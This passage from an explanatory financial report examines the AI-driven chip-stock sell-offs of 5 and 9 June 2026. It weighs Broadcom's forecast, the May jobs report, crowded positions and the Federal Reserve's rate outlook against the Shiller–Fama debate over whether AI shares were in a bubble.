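# The AI stock sell-offs of June 2026 and the debate over a bubble

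## AI shares before June 2026 and the terms of the bubble debate

In June 2026 shares in companies that profit from artificial intelligence fell sharply twice. On Friday 5 June the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange and dominated by technology companies, lost 4.2%. On Tuesday 23 June chip shares fell across the world, and South Korea's main index lost 10% in a day. The falls revived an argument among economists and investment strategists over whether AI shares were in a bubble. Economists have never agreed on a definition of a bubble, but the term roughly means that buyers have pushed prices well beyond anything later profits could justify because they expect prices to go on rising.

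### The rally from April to June

The rally began during the air war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran largely blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf oil reaches the rest of the world. By 30 March the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies, was 9.1% below its record, just short of the 10% fall that traders call a correction. The Nasdaq closed that day at 20,794.64, down 10.5% since the start of the year, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026).

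Nine weeks later both indexes were at all-time highs. On 2 June the Nasdaq closed at 27,093.90, about 30% above its March low, and the S&P 500 had gained 20% over the same period. The S&P 500 had just finished nine straight weeks of gains, its longest run since 2023. The Associated Press' *Wall Street sets more records thanks to booming AI stocks* (2026) attributed the run largely to strong company profits and hopes of a deal that would reopen the strait. Part of the Nasdaq's 30% gain was recovery, since it had to rise nearly 12% from its low to get back to where it began the year.

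The wider economy was less encouraging. Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, cost roughly $70 a barrel before the war. It reached $138 on 7 April, as Hydrocarbon Engineering (2026) reported from US government figures, and still cost $96 on 2 June, eight weeks into a ceasefire. US consumer prices in April were 3.8% higher than a year before, up from 3.3% in March, and gasoline had risen 28.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Excluding food and energy, prices rose 2.8%, so fuel accounts for a good part of the inflation. Inflation matters to shareholders mainly because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fights it by raising interest rates. Even so, Fortune (2026) observed in early May, on one of the few days when investors did react to the war, that they had largely ignored it because of profits and AI announcements.

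For much of the AI boom, investors had favoured the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In 2026 they shifted to the hyperscalers' suppliers, above all chipmakers. The fund manager Vanguard (2026) calculated returns for the six months to 30 June, including June's falls. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of large US-listed chip companies (hereafter the chip index) returned 93%, against 9% for the S&P 500. The "Magnificent Seven", a group that includes most of the hyperscalers along with Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, lost 1%.

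Even among chip companies, the old leader, Nvidia, fell behind. It designs most of the processors that run AI, but its shares were up only about 15% for the year when Slashdot's *'Changing of the Guard'* (2026) relayed a CNBC report from May. In one week that month, its rivals AMD and Intel each gained about 25%, and Micron gained more than 37%. Micron makes memory chips, which store the data that processors work on and had become scarce because of AI demand. By the end of June, the three big memory makers, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, ranked 10th, 13th and 14th among the world's most valuable public companies, according to Prof G Media's *H1 2026* (2026), a newsletter review of the half-year.

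The shift makes sense because hyperscalers' spending is chipmakers' revenue, and chipmakers get paid whether or not the data centres ever become profitable. On 2 June, for example, Alphabet fell 3.9% after it announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling new shares to help pay for its AI investments. Marvell, a chip company, rose 32.5% the same day after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested at a conference that it could be the next company worth a trillion dollars. But chipmakers' sales will last only as long as hyperscalers keep spending.

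### Profits, discounting and the price of a share

A share entitles its owner to a slice of whatever the company pays out in future, mostly as dividends, which come out of profits. Money next year is worth less than money today, so a buyer discounts each future payment, marking it down by the yearly return that the same money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. At a rate of 8%, $100 due in one year is worth about $93 now. The same $100 due in ten years is worth about $46, and in twenty years about $21. The price of the share is the sum of all the discounted payments:

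P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

D₁ is the dividend investors expect in a year's time, D₂ the one after that, and r is the discount rate. The discount rate is the yield on safe government bonds (4.45% on ten-year US bonds on 2 June) plus an extra return for risk. Good news about profits raises the expected dividends and so the price. A higher r lowers the price, and it reduces the value of distant payments most. This matters for AI shares because their buyers are mostly paying for profits expected far in the future.

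A price-earnings ratio is a quick way to gauge how much a share's price depends on future profits. It is the share price divided by the company's yearly profit per share, so a $200 share in a company that earns $10 a share has a ratio of 20. A "forward" ratio uses the profit that analysts forecast for the coming year. If dividends grow forever at a steady rate g, the long sum above simplifies to D₁/(r − g), and the ratio is very sensitive to small changes in r or g. If a company pays out half its profit and r is 8%, its forward ratio is 20 when investors expect growth of 5.5% a year and 25 when they expect 6%. The extra half a percentage point of expected growth raises the price by a quarter. Much of the bubble debate comes from this sensitivity and the fact that nobody can observe expected growth or r directly.

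How expensive shares looked also depended on which price-to-earnings ratio was used. Goldman Sachs' target for the S&P 500, published in late May, implied a forward ratio, which uses forecast profits, of about 21, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'*. A month later Prof G Media gave a figure of 41, against a historical average of 17, for the economist Robert Shiller's ratio, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. The Shiller ratio was much higher because profits had grown fast, leaving the ten-year average well below the forecasts. An investor could not tell from either ratio whether the forecasts were too optimistic, in which case 21 made shares look cheaper than they were, or whether AI had raised profits permanently, in which case 41 made them look too expensive.

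Most of the figures in this debate are for indexes. The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq both weight companies by total market value, so a large company's share price affects the index more than a small one's. If a company that makes up 5% of an index falls by 10%, the index loses 0.5%, and a company that makes up 0.1% would have to gain 500% to offset that. An index can therefore barely change on a day when some of its members move sharply. On 2 June, the Nasdaq rose by 0.03% while Marvell rose by a third and Alphabet fell by 3.9%.

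Weighting by value also means that a rally changes how much each company counts in the index. If a company at 2% of an index doubles in value while the others stay flat, it ends at nearly 4%, and everyone who owns a fund that tracks the index has twice as much money in that company. By June 2026 the ten largest companies made up more than 41% of the S&P 500's value and 33% of its profits, according to figures from JPMorgan Asset Management's David Kelly that Lichtenberg cites. By those figures, investors paid about 40% more for a dollar of profit at the ten than at the other 490 or so.

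### Shiller's bubble and Fama's objection

Shiller and Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Lars Peter Hansen, gave their prize lectures on the same day and disagreed about whether the word "bubble" means anything useful.

In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2013) describes a bubble as a kind of social epidemic. He repeats a definition from his book *Irrational Exuberance*, in which "news of price increases spurs investor enthusiasm" and the enthusiasm spreads from person to person. As it spreads, people repeat and embellish the stories that might justify the higher prices. Envy of other people's gains and a gambler's excitement then draw in new buyers, who may privately doubt that the shares are worth it. Their buying pushes prices up again, which makes more news. Shiller thinks investors in a bubble move as a crowd from one plausible-sounding theory of value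 to another, and he does not consider them crazy. He also thinks a bubble does not have to burst. The booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 did so abruptly, but prices were climbing again within a few years. He sometimes wishes for a different metaphor, and suggests "wind trade", a Dutch term from the tulip mania of the 1600s.

In *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), the published version of a lecture, Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". The requirement that the decline be predictable is hard to meet under the efficient-markets hypothesis, of which Fama is the main author. The hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all available information, so if public evidence showed that AI shares were due for a plunge, holders would sell today and the plunge would happen today. Anyone who calls a bubble is therefore claiming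 to forecast better than the market does, and Fama didn't think that anyone had a record of doing so. Alpha Architect, an investment firm, quotes him as saying in the lecture that confident talk of bubbles rests on "beliefs, not reliable evidence". He told a public radio reporter that he would be convinced if Shiller could predict, say, the next ten bubbles, and Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough (WNIN, 2013).

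The economist John Cochrane attended the lectures and at first thought Shiller had dodged Fama's challenge. Cochrane (2013) complained that Fama had asked for a definition that would let someone find a bubble in the data, and Shiller had offered a theory of why bubbles happen. This seems right as a complaint about measurement. Shiller's account gives no level of enthusiasm at which a boom becomes a bubble, so two people who accept it could still disagree about whether Micron was in one. Cochrane later decided that Shiller knew the difference between a definition and a theory, but wanted economists to rely on informed judgement, with help from psychology, and to stop imitating physics.

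In 1981 Shiller compared US share prices with the dividends that companies later paid, discounted at a constant rate, and found that prices had swung far more than the dividends could justify. Cochrane answers that the discount rate is not constant. If investors demand a high return in frightening times and accept a low one in good times, prices will swing even if nobody is irrational. Any test of whether prices are right also tests an assumption about the discount rate, so prices alone cannot show which explanation is correct. Shiller replies that his tests can still detect fads that the usual tests of market efficiency would miss. In 2026, a forward ratio of 21 could mean either that investors had fooled themselves about profits or that they were content with modest returns.

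Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist, offered Fama a simpler definition in a 2016 conversation for Chicago Booth Review, saying that a bubble is when prices exceed a rational valuation. When Fama asked how to test for that, Thaler conceded that clean tests exist only in unusual cases where the true value is known. His example was a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned no Cuban assets and had traded for years at 10% to 15% less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced warmer relations with Cuba, it jumped to a 70% premium, which is hard to defend as rational. AI shares cannot be checked this way, because nobody knows what Micron's profits in 2035 will be worth. To someone who thinks like Shiller, for example, Marvell's 32.5% rise on 2 June after a flattering remark from Huang looks like pure contagion. Someone who thinks like Fama can answer that Huang knows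 the demand for AI chips about as well as anyone, and that his opinion was new information.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) tests Fama's claim that a sharp rise in prices does not predict unusually low returns afterward. It examines the 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry returned at least 100% over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. Fama was right on average, as these industries did about as well as the market over the next two years. But 21 of the 40 crashed, which the study defines as a fall of 40% or more within two years, while many of the others kept rising. The chance of a crash was about 20% after a run-up that beat the market by 50 percentage points, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. Rising volatility, heavy sales of new shares and unusually steep gains late in the run-up were among the features that helped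 to predict whether an industry would crash.

According to Prof G Media, the chip index rose more than 230% in the 14 months to late June 2026, which almost certainly puts chipmakers in this group. Sales of new shares were also growing, though much of that growth came from outside the chip industry. Taken at face value, the study's percentages imply that a crash in chip shares within two years is more likely than not. But they are less reliable than they look, because the sample has only forty cases and several are the same boom counted under different industries.

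The study also helps to explain why one bad day could not settle the argument. In the cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up first qualified, and rose another 30% in that time. People who warn of a bubble can therefore seem wrong for half a year and still be right, and a sharp drop in the meantime does not prove either side's case. Fama sets a stricter standard. He wants a method that predicts declines repeatedly, so one fall, even a predicted one, would not be enough. He told Chicago Booth Review that crashes do not disprove efficient markets, because information can change a lot in a short time. Thaler's best counterexample was the crash of October 1987, when prices fell by about a quarter with no news that he thought could explain it. The fall of 5 June was much smaller, and it followed a surprisingly strong jobs report and a disappointing forecast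 from a major chipmaker.

On Shiller's account, a fall matters even less, because a bubble need not burst and a price can drop for ordinary reasons. He would want to know why people had bought and whether the falling price changed the stories they told each other, which takes weeks or months to find out. A 4.2% drop from the 2 June close would still have left the Nasdaq about 25% above its March low.

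## 5 June: the Nasdaq falls 4.2% and chip shares have their worst day since 2020

### Broadcom's forecast and the chip losses of 4 June

The sell-off began with Broadcom's quarterly results, published after the market closed on Wednesday 3 June. Broadcom designs custom AI processors for companies such as Alphabet and Meta, which use them as an alternative to Nvidia's more expensive ones. Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip sales of $10.8 billion for the quarter to 3 May, 143% more than a year before. It forecast $16.0 billion for the following quarter, roughly triple the figure of a year earlier.

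Analysts had expected more, though surveys differed on how much. The Asia Business Daily's *Broadcom Projects $16 Billion in Q3 AI Chip Sales* compared the forecast with a Bloomberg consensus of $17.2 billion, a shortfall of 7%. Reuters' *Broadcom's sales and AI chip forecast comes in below expectations, shares tumble* (2026) used an estimate of $16.36 billion from a poll by the data firm Visible Alpha, a shortfall of 2%. Broadcom's forecast for total revenue, $29.4 billion, was higher than the analysts' average of $28.6 billion. For the quarter that had just ended, Reuters said revenue of $22.19 billion missed expectations by $80 million, while the Associated Press said it beat them.

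A gap of 2% to 7% in one quarter's forecast does little to explain why Broadcom lost an eighth of its value. The after-hours trading suggests that investors cared more about the outlook for later AI chip sales. The shares slipped a little when the results came out, then fell much further once the chief executive, Hock Tan, declined to raise the forecast for those sales, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (2026). In March Broadcom had forecast $100 billion of AI chip sales for its 2027 financial year. Tan told analysts on the call that he expected $56 billion for 2026 and repeated that 2027 would bring more than $100 billion, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom sees Q3 revenue growth of 84%*.

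Investors seem to have bought Broadcom's shares expecting a higher figure. Reuters' *Broadcom set to shed $300 billion in value* (2026) reported that the shares had risen 15% in the two weeks before the results, after strong figures from Marvell, and traded at about 30 times forecast profit. Most analysts who follow the company did not think demand was weakening, and at least 22 raised their price targets after the results. They were right for the next few months. In its next quarterly report, Broadcom forecast AI chip sales of $21.7 billion, about a third more than the $16.0 billion that had disappointed investors in June, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*.

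On Thursday 4 June Broadcom closed 12.6% lower, losing about $285 billion in market value, and Micron fell 7.7%. The chip index was down nearly 6% in the morning but finished only 2.2% lower. Investors appear to have moved money from chip shares into parts of the market that had not shared in the AI rally. Financial companies in the S&P 500 gained 2.6%, and nine of the index's eleven sectors finished level or higher, according to Briefing.com's *Broadening participation outweighs tech weakness* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 1.7% to a record. Falling oil prices and bond yields also helped, as BNN Bloomberg's *The Dow leaps to a record as oil prices ease* (2026) noted. By Thursday evening Broadcom's news looked like a fairly small problem confined to chip shares.

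### The losses of 5 June and the records they broke

At 8:30 on Friday morning the Labor Department reported that US employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, nearly twice the number forecast. Traders concluded that the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates before the end of the year. The Nasdaq closed down 4.18% at 25,709.43. The S&P 500 fell 2.64% to 7,383.74, and the Dow fell 1.35% to 50,866.78. The chip index fell 10.26%, according to Schwab Network.

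Reports correctly described 5 June as the worst day since October, since April 2025 and since March 2020, because they referred to different indexes. The more an index depended on chipmakers, the longer it had been since a comparable fall. *Markets have worst day since October* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 had last fallen this far on 10 October 2025, when the Trump administration threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq had its worst day since the tariff shock of April 2025. The chip index had not lost as much in a day since March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

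Chipmakers with US-traded shares lost about $1.3 trillion of market value on Friday, Reuters estimated in *US listed chipmakers' slump erases $1.3 trillion in stock market value* (2026). Nvidia, the most valuable of them, fell only 6.2% but accounted for more than $300 billion of the loss. Marvell, which had risen by a third on Tuesday, fell 17%. Micron fell 13.3%, losing about $150 billion of market value. This was the largest percentage fall in the S&P 500, which Marvell did not join until later in June. Intel and AMD each fell about 11%. Broadcom fell another 7.9%, bringing its two-day loss to almost 20%.

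The losses were large, but prices had been very high. The chip index had set a record on Wednesday, and after falling 12% in two days it was still up 73% for the year. The Nasdaq ended the week 5% below its close of 2 June, half the 10% fall that usually defines a correction.

### Broadcom's results or the jobs report

Most accounts name both Broadcom's results and the jobs report as triggers. Ma correctly says that Broadcom's results started the selling and the jobs report made it worse, but does not say how much each contributed. The timing of Friday's trading gives some indication.

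Chip shares were already falling before the jobs report came out at 8:30. Traders can buy and sell futures, contracts whose value follows an index, before the stock market opens. At 8:07, Nasdaq futures were 329 points below the level implied by Thursday's close, according to Briefing.com's *Futures point to lower open* (2026). By 9:17 they were 419 points below, according to its *Futures point to lower open, S&P weekly win streak at stake* (2026). Nearly four fifths of that 419-point drop therefore came before the jobs report. Dow futures were slightly up at 8:45, according to a report carried by the Miami Herald.

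The later part of the day is harder to explain. The S&P 500's technology sector was down 2.9% at 10:00 and 3.2% at 11:25, but 4.6% by 13:10 and 5.3% at the close. The chip index was down 5.8% at both 10:00 and 11:25, then lost another 4.5 percentage points by the close. When this second slide began, investors had known about the jobs figures for almost three hours and about Broadcom's forecast for a day and a half.

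Explanations also shifted during the day. Briefing.com, which publishes running market updates, headlined its 10:00 report *Semiconductor weakness weighs on major averages* (2026). The 11:25 headline was *Semiconductor weakness and rising yields weigh on market* (2026), though the chip index had not moved since 10:00. By 13:10, *Rising yields add pressure to ongoing semiconductor retreat* (2026) put yields first. Yields may well have kept climbing through the morning and pulled shares down, but people also tend to cite yields when prices are falling and the latest big news is a jobs report.

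Sectors that usually suffer from higher interest rates rose on Friday, which suggests that fear of higher rates was not the main cause of the sell-off. Utilities and property companies borrow heavily and pay steady dividends, which look less attractive when safe bonds pay more. Yet utilities gained 0.8% and real estate 0.7%, according to Briefing.com's *Tech weakness, rising yields ends S&P 500 win streak at nine weeks* (2026). Makers of household staples gained 1.6%. Troise and Veiga noted that S&P 500 companies were close to evenly split between gainers and losers.

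The best evidence that the jobs report contributed to the sell-off comes from small companies, which tend to depend on borrowing and mostly had little to do with the AI rally's leaders. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies, gained about 1.4% on Thursday as yields fell and lost 3.5% on Friday as yields rose. A version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight fell 1.5% on Friday, so the weakness was not confined to a few very large companies. Broadcom's forecast could hardly explain these losses, but the jobs report probably accounts for a fair part of them.

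The rise in yields looks too small to explain the fall in chip shares. The ten-year government bond yield rose from 4.50% just before the report to 4.54% at the close, which was slightly lower than a week earlier. It had been 4.49% on Wednesday, when the chip index set its record. In the simplified price formula D₁/(r − g), with a discount rate (r) of 8% and expected growth (g) of 6%, adding 0.04 percentage points to the discount rate lowers the price by about 2%. A 10% fall requires an extra 0.22 points. Two-year yields, which follow expectations about the Federal Reserve more closely, rose by 0.12 points, but adding all of that to the discount rate for every future year would still lower the price by less than 6%. This is only a rough guide, because a share priced for faster growth would react more strongly and the calculation leaves out any extra return that nervous investors may have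 begun to demand for risk.

Broadcom's forecast is also difficult to accept as the cause of Friday's fall, but for a different reason. Chipmakers lost $1.3 trillion in value that day, more than a thousand times the gap between the forecast and even the higher of the two estimates. The forecast could justify a loss that large only if it signalled years of slower growth for the whole industry. That is possible in theory, since cutting expected growth from 6% to 5.78% in the same formula lowers the price by 10%. But investors already had the forecast throughout Thursday, when the chip index fell only 2.2%.

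Broadcom's results explain why the selling was concentrated in chip shares. The jobs report explains some of the losses elsewhere, and perhaps why the buyers who had helped chip shares recover on Thursday afternoon did not return on Friday. Neither seems large enough to account for a 10% fall in one day, so the size of the fall may also have depended on who owned these shares and how ready they were to sell.

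### Profit-taking and crowded positions

Traders call a position crowded when many investors hold the same shares, often with borrowed money. A modest piece of bad news can then set off a large fall. Some investors sell to keep their profits, and others have to sell because the fall has pushed them past a limit on risk or debt. Their sales lower the price further. Crowding is easy to blame after any sharp fall, but at least one strategist mentioned it before this one. In a report that Zawya carried on Friday morning, before the jobs figures came out, Emmanuel Cau of Barclays called the momentum in AI and chip shares "more shaky" and included crowded positions among the reasons.

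The fullest data come from Goldman Sachs, which lends to hedge funds (private funds that bet on falling prices as well as rising ones) and can see what they trade. On 22 May, the bank reported in *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026) that over the previous month its hedge fund clients had sold more chip shares on balance than shares in any other part of the US market. They still held many chip shares because they had bought heavily since the start of 2025. Their gross leverage, the total of their bets in both directions relative to their own money, was at a record high. Vincent Lin, who helps run the bank's research on these clients, described the sales as ordinary profit-taking and a sign of restraint, "not euphoria". He thought small investors might be behind part of the rally, and said that fund managers who are measured against an index had also been buying.

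Hedge funds then went back to buying just before the fall. Their net purchases of shares in the week to 4 June were the largest in four months, according to Goldman figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds increased equity exposure before abrupt US market pullback*. The purchases covered shares of all kinds around the world, so they do not show that the funds had returned to chipmakers, but they make it harder to believe that professional investors expected Friday's fall. Goldman's figures stop on Thursday, so they cannot show who sold the next day.

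The pattern of losses fits profit-taking reasonably well. Marvell, Micron, Intel and AMD had all risen very fast in the preceding weeks, and they fell by between 11% and 17%. Nvidia, which had lagged behind them all year, fell by 6.2%. Broadcom's forecast does not easily explain Micron's loss, because Micron sells memory chips that were still scarce, and it fell further than Broadcom did on Friday. Ohsung Kwon, chief equity strategist at Wells Fargo, told Reuters that the chip sector had been "way overbought" and did not expect the fall to end its long rise. The pattern could also reflect differences in volatility, since the shares that rise most in a rally tend to fall most in a sell-off, whatever the reason for the selling.

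Leveraged funds are a clearer case of forced selling. They are set up to return two or three times the daily move of a share or an index, so they have to adjust their holdings at the end of every day, whatever their managers think of the shares. Funds Society describes one that doubles the daily move of Micron and was approaching $8 billion. At $8 billion, the fund needs $16 billion of exposure to Micron. If Micron falls 13.25%, as it did on 5 June, the exposure shrinks to $13.9 billion and the fund's value to $5.9 billion. The fund then needs only $11.8 billion of exposure, so it must sell about $2.1 billion at or near the close.

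That is a small amount for a company worth about $1 trillion, though many such sales at once could affect prices in the last minutes of trading. On 5 June the technology sector was already down 4.6% by 13:10, nearly three hours before the close, and it ended the day down 5.3%, so the timing does not suggest that these sales caused most of the fall. Traders who expected the funds to sell may have sold ahead of them, but that is a guess.

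Volatility-controlled funds hold fewer shares when prices swing more widely. Barclays estimated that Friday's fall might later force them to cut the proportion of their money in US stocks by about 14 percentage points, according to Newsquawk's *Commentary on the recent AI-related sell-off and near-term points to watch*. ING, a Dutch bank quoted in the same commentary, thought investors might also sell chip shares to make room for shares in newly listed companies. SpaceX was about to hold its initial public offering, or first sale of shares to the public, at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and investors expected Anthropic and OpenAI to follow.

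### The rebound of 8 June and the second fall

South Korea's main index lost 8.3% on Monday 8 June, but in New York the chip index rose 5.6%, recovering about half of Friday's loss. Intel gained 11.2%, Micron 9.9% and Marvell 9.6%, but Broadcom rose only 2.8%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Leads as Chip Stocks Bounce*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had called Friday's fall a buying opportunity. Mike Wilson, chief equity strategist at Morgan Stanley, called it "a healthy reset", Roytburg (2026) reported at midday in *The AI trade's worst day in a year became a buying opportunity*.

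The rest of the market was weaker than chip shares by Monday's close. The Nasdaq finished 0.9% higher and the S&P 500 0.3% higher, both well below their highs for the day, and the Dow lost 0.2%, according to Briefing.com's *Chip rebound powers gains, but broader weakness caps advance* (2026). Chipmakers won back half of Friday's loss even though the ten-year bond yield, at 4.56% late on Monday, was slightly above Friday's close. This is another reason to doubt that interest rates caused most of Friday's fall.

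The fall on Tuesday 9 June is even harder to explain by either trigger. Chip shares opened higher and then dropped sharply. Micron went from a gain of 4.2% to a loss of 7.6%, and at 1 p.m. Marvell was down 13.3% and the Nasdaq 2.9%. Yet oil prices and bond yields were lower than on Monday, and more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen. *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week* (Choe, 2026) reports these figures but gives no clear cause. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was down more than 4% at its worst. By 2:34 p.m. it had narrowed its loss to 2%, and the chip index was down 3.2%, according to *Technology Megacaps Slump as Rotation Trade Gathers Momentum* (Menton, 2026).

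The coming share sales offer a partial explanation. OpenAI had announced on Monday that it had filed confidentially for a share offering, and SpaceX was due to start trading on Friday 12 June. JPMorgan found that hedge funds cut their holdings of the largest US technology companies just before that date, and Vanda Research's figures show that small investors sold more individual shares than they bought on each of the three days to Wednesday 10 June, as Quartz (2026) reported. But JPMorgan also saw stronger demand for chipmakers than for software companies. If investors were raising cash for SpaceX, they do not seem to have raised most of it by selling the shares that fell furthest on Tuesday.

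Crowded positions explain 9 June better, though mostly because there are so few other plausible explanations. When a share swings by a tenth of its value within a few hours, on a day with no important news about its business, many of its owners are probably unsure whether to keep it. The wider market ended the day calmly. The S&P 500 closed down 0.3% at 7,386.65, according to Briefing.com's *Semiconductor stocks moving higher* (2026). The Nasdaq lost about 1% and the Dow gained 0.2%. After two days of violent trading in chip shares, the S&P 500 was within three points of its 5 June close.

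## Why higher interest rates threatened AI share prices

Many investors treated the jobs report of 5 June as bad news for AI shares, even though it was good news about the US economy. They expected the Federal Reserve to respond by raising interest rates, and shares that depend on distant profits lose more value than most when rates rise. The Fed did raise rates in September, but it is much less clear that higher rates did AI shares serious harm.

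### The May jobs report

US employers added 172,000 jobs in May, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Economists had expected between 80,000 and 88,000, depending on the survey. The bureau also raised its figures for March and April by a combined 93,000, including 64,000 for April, as the financial news service MNI reported in *Stronger Than Expected May Jobs, Rate Hike Projected by Year End*. Unemployment stayed at 4.3%.

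The law requires the Fed to keep prices stable and employment high. It pursues both goals mainly by moving the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. It cuts the rate when hiring is weak and raises it when inflation is high. Inflation in the spring of 2026 was far above the Fed's 2% target. The Fed might still have held off raising the rate, or even cut it, if the Iran war had begun to put Americans out of work, but after the May report it was hard to argue that this had happened.

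Some observers thought the report was weaker than it looked. Health care, leisure and hospitality, and local government accounted for about 160,000 of the 172,000 jobs, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Resilient hiring data and stubborn inflation push rate jump odds above 60%* (2026). Wages were growing by 3.4% a year, more slowly than prices. Christopher Hodge, chief US economist at the brokerage Natixis, told clients that the job market was stable but not hot and that the bar for raising rates was still high, as Ma reported that day.

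Another view was that hiring for the football World Cup, which opened in North America on 11 June, had inflated the figure. The leisure jobs fit that explanation, but it does little to explain why the March and April figures were also revised up. MNI said the weather and seasonal adjustment might also have boosted the figure, though it still called the broader trend strong. May does look unusual in hindsight. Employers added an average of only 67,000 jobs a month over the 12 months before November, according to ABC News' *What does the weak jobs report mean for interest rates?* (2026).

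### How to read the odds of a rate rise

News reports on 5 June gave very different odds that the Fed would raise rates by December. *Wall Street ends sharply lower as chips stocks slide* (Culp and Singh, 2026) put them at 42.7%, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald at 68.4%, another report at 72.7%, and Mortgage Professional America at more than 98%. At least three of these figures came from the same online tool, FedWatch.

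CME Group, which produces FedWatch, also runs the exchange where futures on the federal funds rate trade. Each contract covers one month. Its price is 100 minus the average rate that traders expect for that month, so a price of 96.94 implies a rate of 3.06%. FedWatch turns these prices into odds by assuming that the Fed moves rates only in steps of 0.25 percentage points. In CME Group's example from September 2022, prices implied that the rate would rise from 2.335% to 3.06% at one meeting. That rise of 0.725 percentage points equals 2.9 steps, which FedWatch converts to a 90% chance of three steps and a 10% chance of two.

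Five meetings remained in 2026, counting June's, so FedWatch had to combine the odds for all of them. CME Group's *The CME FedWatch Tool Aggregated Enhancement Explained* gives a simpler example with two meetings, each with a 50% chance of a rise. FedWatch multiplies the chances along every possible path, which gives a 25% chance of no rise, a 50% chance of exactly one and a 25% chance of two. The chance of at least one rise is therefore 75%.

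The tool also has an "aggregated" view, which divides the total expected change by a quarter-point. Two 50% chances of a quarter-point rise add up to an expected rise of a quarter-point, so this view gives 100%. A reader could therefore get 50%, 75% or 100% as the chance of a rise from the same prices.

The reports of 5 June fit this pattern well. The 42.7% is probably the chance of exactly one rise by December, while 68.4% and 72.7% look like the chance of at least one, perhaps at different times of day. That leaves 26% to 30% for two or more rises. With those odds, the expected number of rises is about one, which matches an aggregated reading of 98%. If so, Mortgage Professional America was wrong to describe the 98% as the odds of an increase, because the same prices implied a nearly 30% chance that rates would not rise at all. Roytburg, citing Oxford Economics, reported that traders had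 fully priced in a rise, but this did not mean they were certain of one either.

The jobs report led traders to expect an interest rate rise sooner. FedWatch's odds of a rise by December went from 52% on Thursday night to 68.4% the next day. A separate estimate by the data company LSEG went from 48% to 65%, according to another Reuters report in the Miami Herald. MNI noted that futures prices had implied a rise by March 2027 before the jobs report and by December afterwards, about three months earlier.

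Futures prices also reflect more than forecasts, because investors usually want some extra return, called a term premium, for the risk that rates will move against them. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that the manager of its market operations thought term premiums had pushed up the market's figures. When the Fed surveyed market participants before its June meeting, the median answer for the most likely path of rates was no change until early 2027 and then a cut.

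### Treasury yields and the Fed's June meeting

The federal funds rate is an overnight rate, but investors in AI shares look decades ahead. Government bond yields link the two. The ten-year yield is roughly the average overnight rate that investors expect over the next ten years, plus a term premium. A quarter-point rise that the Fed reversed after a year would add only 0.025 percentage points to that average, so yields move much more when investors expect a rise to last or others to follow.

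On 5 June the two-year yield reached its highest level since February 2025, but the ten-year yield rose by only about 0.04 percentage points after the jobs report. The ten-year yield gained about 0.2 points between the Fed's meetings in late April and mid-June, which left it about half a point higher than before the Iran war. According to the Fed's minutes, the rise since April came from real yields, meaning yields after expected inflation. That was worse for shareholders than a rise caused by inflation, which would probably have lifted companies' sales and profits in dollars as well.

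The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee met on 16 and 17 June, for the first time under its new chair, Kevin Warsh. It voted 12 to 0 to keep its rate between 3.5% and 3.75% (Federal Reserve, 2026), but dropped earlier wording that had suggested its next move would be a cut. Yardeni Research's *FOMC SEP Monitor* shows that the members' forecast for inflation in 2026 had risen to 3.6%, from 2.7% in March.

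Officials' forecasts for interest rates had changed even more. In March, none had expected a rise in 2026 and 12 had expected a cut. In June, nine expected at least one rise and only one expected a cut, according to NAM's *Fed Holds Rates Steady, Some Officials Predict Hikes* (2026), a summary by a manufacturers' trade group. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.8%, which reflected an even split between those who expected a rise and those who did not, rather than agreement on a small rise. Warsh had declined to submit a forecast, so there were 18, and the median was halfway between the two middle ones. Probably nobody at the meeting had forecast that figure.

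At his press conference, Warsh refused to say what the Fed might do next and joked that his colleagues had written their forecasts in pencil. Asked whether rates were high enough to restrain the economy, he called the effect "uneven", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). He thought rates were holding back housing somewhat but said he would find it hard to say the same of financial markets. Holders of AI shares could reasonably conclude that falling share prices would do little to stop him from raising rates.

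The AI spending that produced chipmakers' profits also added to inflation, and so was one of the reasons the Fed might raise rates. The Fed's economists listed demand from building data centres among the causes of higher inflation, along with tariffs and energy costs. Many officials expected this demand to keep pushing up the prices of electricity and technology products. Warsh described a race between the demand that AI investment creates and the extra output that AI may eventually make possible. The Fed can measure the demand now but can only guess when the extra output will come and how large it will be.

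After the meeting, futures prices implied that a rate rise by September was more likely than no change, according to another Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Ma (2026) reported that by 27 June the odds of at least one rise by the end of the year had reached 77%, though a few forecasters still expected cuts.

### What half a percentage point does to a share price

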